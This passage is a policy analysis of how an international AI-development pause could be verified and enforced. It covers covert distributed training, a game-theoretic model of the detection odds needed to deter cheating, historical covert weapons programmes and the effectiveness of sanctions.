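All these results depend on the 5% starting probability, which nobody can measure for a single rival. After the same alarm, an official who began with a 1% suspicion of cheating would raise it to 7%, while one who began at 50% would raise it to 89%. Two honest analysts could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether to punish.

Rivals may also start with too much suspicion. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans who fear losing an AI race to China overreact to selective evidence, such as by mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements or treating one example as typical of the whole country. Qian is writing about China's open progress in AI, and hidden progress would leave even more room for such mistakes. A joint team could reduce them by agreeing in advance on what would count as proof.

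### Distributed training and better algorithms

Distributed training means training one model on chips in several places that exchange results over a network. Google has already trained versions of its Gemini model across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, they think a government set on violating an agreement would pay the extra cost. Searchers would then have to look for 20 sites of 6 megawatts each instead of one 120-megawatt site.

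A chip register makes spreading chips across smaller sites less useful to the violator. A site with 5,000 unregistered chips would be illegal however ordinary it looked, and the violator would still have to obtain 100,000 chips that inspectors couldn't trace to the project.

The harder case for the draft treaty is a large network of clusters that each fall below the 16-chip limit. The draft forbids unregistered clusters from working together, but an inspector who found one might be unable to prove that it was part of a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this memory limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a leading model on such a network and required five times as many sites.

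A project spread across more sites is more likely to be discovered. If each site had a 0.01% chance per year of leading inspectors to the whole network, their yearly chance of finding it would be 18% with 2,000 sites and 63% with 10,000. MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and thinks it highly unlikely that the project could stay secret. The simulations are based on much smaller published experiments, and better methods of distributed training could reduce the number of sites needed.

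Better algorithms are a more general problem, because they reduce the number of chips that every kind of project needs. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite, a model that needs 5,000 H100s today would need about 560 in two years, and the site's power would fall from 6 megawatts to about 0.7. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so a project that could get them would need even less power.

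Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another such jump could turn a cluster that inspectors considered harmless into a dangerous one, with little warning.

Plan A accepts part of this risk by publishing nearly all AI research, which would let governments and outside experts check it but also let covert projects read it. One author estimates that about 38% of all progress in AI capabilities would leak to covert projects in a usable form, compared with 7% if auditors and researchers worked in near-total isolation. Plan A therefore calls for most progress to come from larger numbers of monitored chips, which a covert project can't copy. It also predicts that lie detectors and chip monitoring will improve enough by 2040 for governments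 to be very confident that no covert project exists.

A search with a 20% chance of success each year would have an 89% chance of finding a ten-year covert project before it finished. If better algorithms let the project finish in two years, that chance would fall to 36%.

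## How much detection would an agreement between rival states need?

A fairly low chance of detection could be enough to deter two rival states from cheating on an AI pause, according to a model that the economist Gan published in November 2026. In his main example, they need only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement also lasts only about a year and a half, because the monitoring it needs eventually costs more than the two countries would pay.

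### Four possible outcomes

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower about six months behind it. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months and to continue their safety research. Obeying is worth a good deal in this model because it preserves an agreement that both countries value, whereas the earlier condition for a single violator treated obeying as worth zero.

Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 unit and sole control of advanced AI at another 4. In an open race, each expects to get half of that control. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 units, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

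| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

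### How much detection removes the temptation

With monitoring, the two countries first agree on how much to have, and both pay for it. Each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If one cheats, monitors may discover this within the response window, while the other country still has time to act. The other country would then want to restart its own programme, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater would end up in a race too, with a payoff of 1.0.

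Let P be the chance that monitors find a secret advance within the response window. A country that cheats on a compliant rival expects

P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2 = 3.2 − 2.2P

Complying gives it 2.5. Both options include the same monitoring bill, so the bill doesn't affect the choice. Complying is at least as good when

P ≥ 0.7/2.2

which is about 32%. This is low because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. A successful breakout is worth only 0.7 more than cooperation, while getting caught costs 1.5.

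At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is twice the follower's six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. A 32% chance of detection over 12 months is equivalent to about 0.032 detections a month, so monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project, usually far too late to stop it.

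A government could accept those odds only if it was confident that its rival reasoned as the model assumes. If the rival's leaders were overconfident or wanted control more than expected, they might cheat anyway and would probably succeed. The countries would need six times as much monitoring to cut the chance of a successful breakout from 68% to 10%.

### What the countries would pay for monitoring

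Each country will pay for monitoring only if the agreement still leaves it better off than a race. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The monitoring that deters cheating at the start costs each country 0.86, which leaves it with 1.64.

If each country spent the full 1.5 on monitoring, the chance of detection over the 12-month window would be 49%. An agreement is therefore possible with any detection chance between 32% and 49%. A 90% chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. In this example, the countries can afford enough monitoring to discourage a rational cheater, but far too little to be confident of catching one.

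In the model, the two countries could fail even within this range. If each expects the other to advance, racing is the best choice for both, however much monitoring they have paid for. They would also need some reason at the start to trust that the other side meant to comply.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so that their compute doubles every six months. The follower stays just as far behind, because neither country is using the new chips to improve its models. But the later in the pause it starts a secret project, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to catch up.

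The chance of detection within the window has to stay at 32%, so monitors have to work faster as the window gets shorter. The table gives the monthly rates in Gan's example as yearly probabilities.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Yearly detection probability needed | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 32% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 36% | 1.49 |
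| 12 | 8.6 | 41% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 48% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 55% | 0.70 |

By month 24, cooperation is worth less than the 1.0 that each country would get from a race. The two are equal at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to about 6.9 months. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for the monitoring.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8. By then, the follower would need more time to catch up than remained in the 36-month pause. The leader would therefore restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed, and the model would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

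Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. The main example assumes that a country can restart as soon as it learns of a violation. If restarting took one month, the agreement would hold only until month 14.8, and if it took two, until month 10.9. If a treaty set a fixed deadline for detection, that deadline would become too late as the pause continued. Discovering a project after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year into it, the same delay would give the follower time to overtake the leader.

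The countries could make the agreement last longer by also committing to equal safety research and checking that both sides did it. This would lower the risk of catastrophe under cooperation, so each country would have more to lose from cheating. In Gan's example, these commitments extend the agreement to month 25.5. A freeze on the number of chips would help more if it also covered hidden chips, since growing compute is the only thing that shortens the window in this model.

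An agreement is harder to sustain between more equal rivals. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for in the main example. They could reach an agreement if monitoring cost half as much.

### Adding a penalty

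In Gan's model, a cheater's only punishment is a return to the race. Suppose instead that the cheater also suffers a penalty worth F, such as lost trade. This extension and the calculations based on it are original and not part of Gan's paper. A country that is caught now gets 1.0 − F, and the condition for deterrence becomes

P ≥ 0.7/(2.2 + F)

If F is 1, the cheater ends up with nothing and the required chance of detection falls from 32% to 22%. The countries could sustain this lower level of monitoring for longer, so with the other figures unchanged, the agreement would hold until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. But if the countries monitored only this much, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 78% of the time.

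If monitors never make mistakes, such a penalty should make joining more attractive, because a country that complies is never penalized and spends less on monitoring. A government that wanted to keep open the option of cheating would object, but by objecting it would also give the others reason to suspect it.

False alarms change how much detection the agreement needs. Suppose a compliant country has a 10% chance of being wrongly found guilty during the 12-month window, and the other country then restarts the race and imposes the penalty. The innocent country gets 1.0 − F instead of 2.5. The table shows how much detection is needed to deter cheating at the start of the pause, and how much joining would be worth after paying for that much monitoring, compared with 1.0 for a race.

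| Penalty F | Detection needed with no false alarms | Value of joining with no false alarms | Detection needed with 10% false alarms | Value of joining with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 1.64 | 39% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 22% | 1.94 | 30% | 1.46 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.27 | 19% | 1.38 |
| 10 | 6% | 2.37 | 15% | 0.98 |

With false alarms, a moderate penalty still makes joining more attractive than no penalty. But at a penalty of 10, the risk of being wrongly punished outweighs the saving on monitoring, and the country would rather race. These figures leave out the harm a country suffers when its rival is wrongly accused and the agreement collapses. Including that harm would make joining less attractive at every level of penalty.

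Negotiators who want heavy penalties therefore have to reduce false alarms first, or let an accused country clear itself before punishment begins. They would also have to find a penalty that other states could impose on a major power.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan writes that no evidence guides the payoffs he assigns to survival and control, and the result is sensitive to them. In the same calculation, if control of advanced AI were worth 8 units instead of 4, the agreement would need a 50% chance of detection and would hold only until about month 11.

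Both governments must also roughly agree on how large the risks are. Suppose one of them thinks each of the three catastrophe risks is half as large as the example assumes. For that government, a breakout is worth 3.7, cooperation 2.65 and a race 1.6. Deterring it would require a 50% chance of detection, but it gains so little from the agreement that it would support a chance of only 37%. The agreement then fails, even if the other government accepts the original figures. Research that brought the two governments' estimates closer together could therefore help as much as better inspections.

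More fear doesn't always help, however. If leaders think a race is extremely dangerous, they may let a cheater win rather than restart their own programme. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race that began at the start of the pause would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader's threat to restart isn't believable and monitoring can't deter anyone. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

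Another assumption is that overtaking the leader, even briefly, decides the contest. That might be true if, for example, a country could use its AI to disable its rival's programme. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader overtaken during a pause restarts when the pause ends and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have far less reason to cheat.

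In the model, every finding is also true and public, and the other country acts on it. In practice, evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message that a government is unwilling to reveal. If leaders acted on only half of correct findings, monitors would need a 64% chance of detection to produce the same 32% chance of a response. Monitoring at that level would cost each country about 2.3 at the example's prices, which is more than it gains from the agreement.

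### Inspectors and spies

The model includes the money and staff that monitoring requires, but not the secrets it exposes. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that the information that proves compliance can also help a rival find targets or learn about other weapons.

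The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

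According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again accepted the principle of inspections in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviets would allow no more than two or three. The Harvard Crimson commented the following month that both sides had tacitly conceded the main point, since the Americans had admitted that a few inspections were enough by asking for only seven, and the Soviets seemed to think that three would do them no harm.

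As an article in the military affairs magazine War on the Rocks points out, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

An invented example shows why the difference could matter. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, six of which were secret tests, and visiting the site of a test always exposed it. Three visits to sites picked at random would have a 32% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 62% chance. With the payoffs in Gan's model, three visits would be just enough to deter cheating, but a government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a cheater would still have good reason to ask for seven.

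The two countries never agreed on a number. Instead, they left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both countries kept testing underground for decades. Governments might make a similar bargain over AI by limiting the huge data centres that satellites can see and leaving out research on small clusters, although that research could matter a great deal.

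### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. War on the Rocks draws on this work to compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many legitimate commercial secrets.

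AI data centres fall somewhere between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. From this they could learn how quickly a country could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work.

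Better analysis doesn't necessarily solve this problem. War on the Rocks argues that AI tools that help monitors spot a forbidden training run would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. For example, a series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government would also have to worry about what its rival could learn from stored records years later with more powerful AI.

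Exposed secrets could easily prevent an agreement in Gan's example. If each unit of monitoring did as much damage by exposing secrets as it cost in money and staff, its total burden would double, and there would be no agreement. A country that feared its rival's spying more than its rival's cheating might therefore refuse even cheap, accurate inspections.

As a remedy, the War on the Rocks article proposes separating proof of compliance from everything else in the records, and letting the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Chips could use cryptography to prove how they had been used without revealing the training method, but the article says it is conjecture that this would work against a hostile government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discusses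 three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It notes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Political change can also make governments more willing to accept inspectors. Vaynman argues in a later book that agreements become possible when a change of leader or social unrest makes a rival's future behaviour uncertain. States that had expected the rival to deceive them may then take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive inspections. If she is right, an AI agreement may depend on negotiators having a workable inspection plan ready at such a time.

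### How long a deal might last

An agreement can also collapse even if nobody cheats. One of Plan A's authors estimates about a 50% chance that its deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, though this is one forecaster's judgement about a hypothetical deal. If the risk were constant over time, it would be about 7% a year, 10% over the 18.9 months of Gan's example and 29% over the five-year pause that Plan A recommends.

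Expecting a breakdown also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose a government believes that, whatever it does, there is a 50% chance the agreement will collapse into a race, and that the collapse would come too late to stop a secret project of its own. Complying is then worth 1.75 on average, halfway between the values of cooperation and a race. The chance of detection needed to deter that government rises from 32% to 66%, while the highest chance it would pay for falls to 28%. If both governments believed this, their pessimism could prevent an agreement that would otherwise have worked.

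Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A underestimates these political problems. Monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but it can't give the country a reason to keep accepting that rule as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He also sees a conflict over who benefits. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to research and time to catch up, which might make it unacceptable in Washington, but a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

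This conflict is harder to resolve in Gan's model. A large American lead gives the United States more time to respond to a secret Chinese project, so the agreement needs less monitoring. But if that lead makes China expect to do worse in a race, China has less to lose from being caught. When the leader's expected share of control in a race rises from 50% to 55%, the example agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

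Plan A proposes putting new data centres where the rival could easily destroy them, to limit the damage if the agreement breaks down. American ones would be in Mongolia, near China, and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could then keep a huge stock of chips for a sudden race. Friedman objects that in a crisis governments would be tempted to seize or destroy these exposed sites first, perhaps because of a false alarm.

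He would start with narrower measures, such as having the states notify each other of certain activities and allow limited inspections of declared civilian data centres. War on the Rocks similarly considers an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, without limiting their size. Each country would get some warning of what the other was building and could continue its own development.

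A modest agreement of this kind could also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement's stability by how much defecting first would improve a country's chance of winning the race. In Gan's example, if a breakout were worth 2.8 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the required chance of detection would fall from 32% to 17%. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign, because warning its rival would cost it part of that advantage.

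## Can a state that is caught be punished?

In 1961, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing about how to detect secret ones, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?". He thought they were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his warning that even excellent inspections won't deter a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé had made the same argument a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), a study of deterrence and detection he wrote at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

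Iklé thought an injured country could respond with "restorative" measures, such as resuming its own nuclear tests, to put itself back where it would have been without the treaty. He expected these measures to deter only weakly, because a cheater would gain an advantage if it escaped detection and would be no worse off than without the treaty if it was caught. Punitive measures, such as a long military build-up, could leave the cheater worse off, but the injured country would have to pay for them and accept a greater risk of conflict. He also expected economic sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and to weaken as public attention moved on.

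### Three secret weapons programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its programme, which at its height employed perhaps 60,000 people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

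In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. They also wanted his cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms cuts at the time, and they imposed no sanctions, which is the kind of restraint Iklé had predicted.

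Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia agreed to visits by British and American experts but never opened its main military biological sites to them. Western governments later paid to convert former weapons plants and employ their scientists. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime.

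Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre to check the material it had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked secretly in other buildings on the same site. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the type that can fuel a bomb. The programme grew from a few hundred people to several thousand.

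Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The 1991 ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere, and a defector told American officials about the enrichment equipment. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors then destroyed the facilities, and the sanctions the UN had imposed over Kuwait stayed in place until 2003. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after disputes over inspections, as a precedent for using force to uphold an AI treaty.

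Iran began secret work on enrichment centrifuges in about 1985. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a plant at Natanz, where Iran planned to install about 50,000 centrifuges. The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006, and Iran kept building. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran had about 19,000 by 2013.

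Much harsher sanctions on Iranian oil and banking preceded a 2015 deal under which Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to levels much closer to weapons grade. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later.

| Programme | Scale | Time hidden | How it came to light | What followed |
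|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Perhaps 60,000 people | About 14 years under the convention | An anthrax leak, then a defector | Private pressure and no sanctions |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Several thousand people | About 9 years | Inspections after a lost war, and a defector | Destruction of the facilities, long sanctions and bombing |
| Iranian enrichment | A plant for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 17 years | An exiled opposition group | Sanctions after four years, sabotage, a deal and airstrikes |

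The three programmes stayed hidden for a combined total of about 40 years before they were discovered. That is roughly a 7% chance of discovery per year, or 2.5% over a four-month training run. This is a very rough comparison because it leaves out programmes that were found quickly and any still undiscovered. A large AI data centre would also be easier to see from space than a laboratory growing anthrax.

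Even after Natanz was exposed, the UN took 52 months to impose its first sanctions on Iran, enough time for thirteen consecutive four-month training runs. The violator's strength also seems to have mattered. Other countries bombed Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but nobody bombed the biological weapons plants of the Soviet Union, which had them.

### How often economic sanctions work

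*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 600 sanctions programmes were in force in 2023, three times as many as ten years earlier. It also describes how expert opinion has changed. In 1990, economists tended to think that sanctions would force Iraq out of Kuwait within a year. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars expected sanctions to seriously damage Russia's economy but not to persuade it to withdraw.

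Researchers disagree about how often sanctions succeed. The best-known count, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, found success in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of those 40 successes, which would be about 4% of all the cases. He thought force had decided 18 of the others, and in another eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded.

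Much of the disagreement about how often sanctions work is about what counts as success. If negotiated settlements count, the success rate is between 40.8% and 56.3%, according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. That definition could be far too generous for an AI treaty. A government that agreed to give up half of its hidden chips would have made a real concession, but the other half might be enough to finish the project.

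Success also depends on the type of sanction. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, puts the success rate of conventional trade and financial sanctions at about 40%. Most targeted sanctions, such as bans on luxury goods, succeed only about 20% of the time. Yet governments now avoid the harshest measures. Felbermayr and colleagues report that complete trade bans affected 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s and less than 0.1% since 2003.

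*International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) explains that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the countries imposing them can bear their own losses for longer than the target can resist, close off other suppliers and customers, and convince the target that the sanctions will end if it complies. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations left oil out of its sanctions because members feared a wider war and harm to their own economies. Italy kept fighting, and the League's members gave up the sanctions.

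Gradual escalation can also help the target by giving companies time to find substitutes. But governments tend to escalate gradually when evidence is uncertain, and evidence of a covert AI project would often be uncertain at first.

### Why threats can work when sanctions fail

These success rates probably understate what the threat of sanctions can achieve. A government that would eventually give in to sanctions does better to give in before they start, so the sanctions that researchers count are those imposed on the most stubborn governments. Iacoviello notes evidence of this selection effect in earlier decades, when large countries often got what they wanted by threat alone.

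Suppose 100 governments are considering a forbidden weapons programme, and sanctions would harm 70 of them more than the programme would benefit them. If those 70 believe the threat, they never start. The other 30 go ahead, and sanctions later stop three of them. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would find a 10% success rate, although the policy had prevented or stopped 73 of the 100 programmes.

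In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found a similar pattern in real nuclear programmes, using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s, the US Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing penalties into law. States that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security then became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. The states that still started them were insulated and inward-looking, and imposing sanctions on them rarely worked.

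South Korea and Taiwan both gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller argues that a credible threat of sanctions can even stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned.

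Other things may explain part of this result. A country that relies on American protection has less need for its own bomb, and it may fear losing that protection more than losing trade. An AI treaty would have less to offer such a country if its leaders wanted superintelligence for economic reasons. Even so, sanctions that fail against the few governments caught with covert AI projects may still be deterring many others.

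Governments also need reason to believe that compliance will protect them. Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) that the United States has weakened this belief. Iraq dismantled its illegal weapons programmes after 1991, but the sanctions stayed and an American-led invasion overthrew its government in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States restored sanctions.

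The same problem could weaken the threat to cut off a country's chips. A threat deters cheating only if the country would lose something it could otherwise keep. Iacoviello notes that few expect the United States to lift its restrictions on chipmaking technology for China, whatever China does. If China expects to lose access to all advanced American chips even if it complies, threatening to cut them off gives it no further reason to comply. Negotiators could restore the threat by letting compliant countries buy chips for monitored data centres.

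### Sanctions against a great power

China sold the United States about $440 billion worth of goods in 2024, equal to roughly 2.3% of its economy. Suppose Chinese leaders expected to lose all of those sales for five years if a covert project was discovered, and counted every dollar as a loss. The penalty would be $2.2 trillion. If they valued success at $10 trillion, and discovery would also stop the project, the chance of discovery in time would have to be at least 82% to deter them. These figures are illustrative, and the real loss would be smaller, because exporters would find other customers and save the cost of making the unsold goods. If the loss were a quarter as large, the required chance would be 95%.

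A government that thinks superintelligence would decide the balance of power may be willing to accept any economic loss to get it. Trade sanctions would then matter mainly if they slowed the project, for example by cutting off chips or chipmaking equipment. Such sanctions would be less effective against a project whose chips were already running than against one that still needed more hardware.

A great power can also retaliate. In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare-earth metals and magnets, which factories around the world need to make cars, electronics and weapons. Under a truce later that year, China suspended some of its restrictions, and the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Retaliation therefore helped weaken the kind of measure an AI treaty might rely on.

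Punishing the United States could be harder still. American companies own much of the world's AI compute, and banks around the world depend on the dollar. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle slow a covert American project, because American chip companies rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but both countries depend on the United States for their security. By Miller's reasoning, this dependence would leave them poorly placed to deter the United States, which could easily deter them.

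A broad coalition would help, but its members might disagree about the danger. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries little interest in Iraq's. Some governments also found it easier to dispute American evidence than to act on it. Supporters of an AI treaty would say that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. Governments that agreed would have more reason to join in sanctions than they had over North Korea, but many would probably keep trading if they thought the project threatened only a rival.

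### When a government protects a company

A government can avoid much of this pressure by saying that a company acted on its own. It might promise an investigation, let the company continue while officials gather evidence, and then punish a few junior managers. Foreign governments would lose months and might never find out who gave the orders.

International law makes it hard to hold a state responsible for a private group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The court held that financing, arming and training the rebels did not make the United States legally responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have needed effective control over the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government that gave an AI laboratory money and chips could similarly deny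 that it controlled the laboratory's training runs.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues avoids most of this argument. It makes each member responsible for preventing forbidden research on its territory, whether or not the government ordered it. If a company in one country hires an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, each government has to stop the part of the work on its territory. Accusers need to show only that the work took place and that the government didn't prevent it.

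This rule could punish a government that had honestly failed to notice a small company's project. Enforcers could reduce that risk by giving the government a short deadline to shut down the project, hand over its records and let inspectors in. An innocent government would have good reason to agree, and one that refused would become responsible for the project. The deadline would have to be days rather than months to be useful against a fast project.

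Other countries can prosecute the executives of a company that its government protects, but that government may retaliate. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because American prosecutors had charged her with fraud linked to sanctions on Iran. Within days China detained two Canadians. It released them in September 2021, just after American prosecutors reached a deal that let her go home. After this case, smaller countries might hesitate to arrest the head of a Chinese AI laboratory, even if a treaty supported the arrest.

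### States that import their chips

Most countries can't make advanced AI chips, and they can't replace American suppliers as easily as China can. A country with a growing AI industry could lose its future chips, its rented computing power and its foreign cloud companies at once. Miller's finding applies best to such countries, since they have a great deal to lose before they start covert development.

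Suppose a covert project would be worth $50 billion to such a country, and discovery would stop the project and cost the country $100 billion in lost investment and trade. A 33% chance of discovery in time would be enough to deter the country, compared with 82% in the example of China. The supplier could also act quickly, without a vote at the United Nations, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within hours and a chip manufacturer can cancel an order.

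A chip embargo, however, stops future deliveries but leaves a country with the chips it already has. A government that had hidden a thousand H100s could finish its four-month training run before it needed any replacements. Remote switches that disable chips, or inspectors who seize them, would be much more useful against such a project.

Another country could also supply what the sanctions cut off. Iacoviello uses the term "black knight" for a country that keeps trading with a sanctioned state, for profit or strategic advantage. China could offer its own chips to a country that the United States had cut off, though they might be slower or scarce. If both powers belonged to the treaty, a smaller country would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

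A small country may also escape punishment because a great power needs it for something else. In the 1980s the United States suspected that Pakistan was developing a nuclear bomb, but it kept sending aid because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut off most of the aid in 1990, after the Soviet army left, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A country that hosted an important military base or produced a scarce metal might hope for similar treatment over AI.

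### From a complaint to an airstrike

The draft treaty would let governments escalate much faster than they did over Iran. A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation did not resolve the complaint, the accuser could take it to the treaty's Executive Council. The council could order more monitoring, require the accused to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

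The council could also send inspectors to a suspected site, and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours. If everyone cooperated, inspectors could be inside about a week after the first complaint. That is soon enough to interrupt the warehouse's four-month run, but a site with 10,000 chips could pass the cap in little more than a day.

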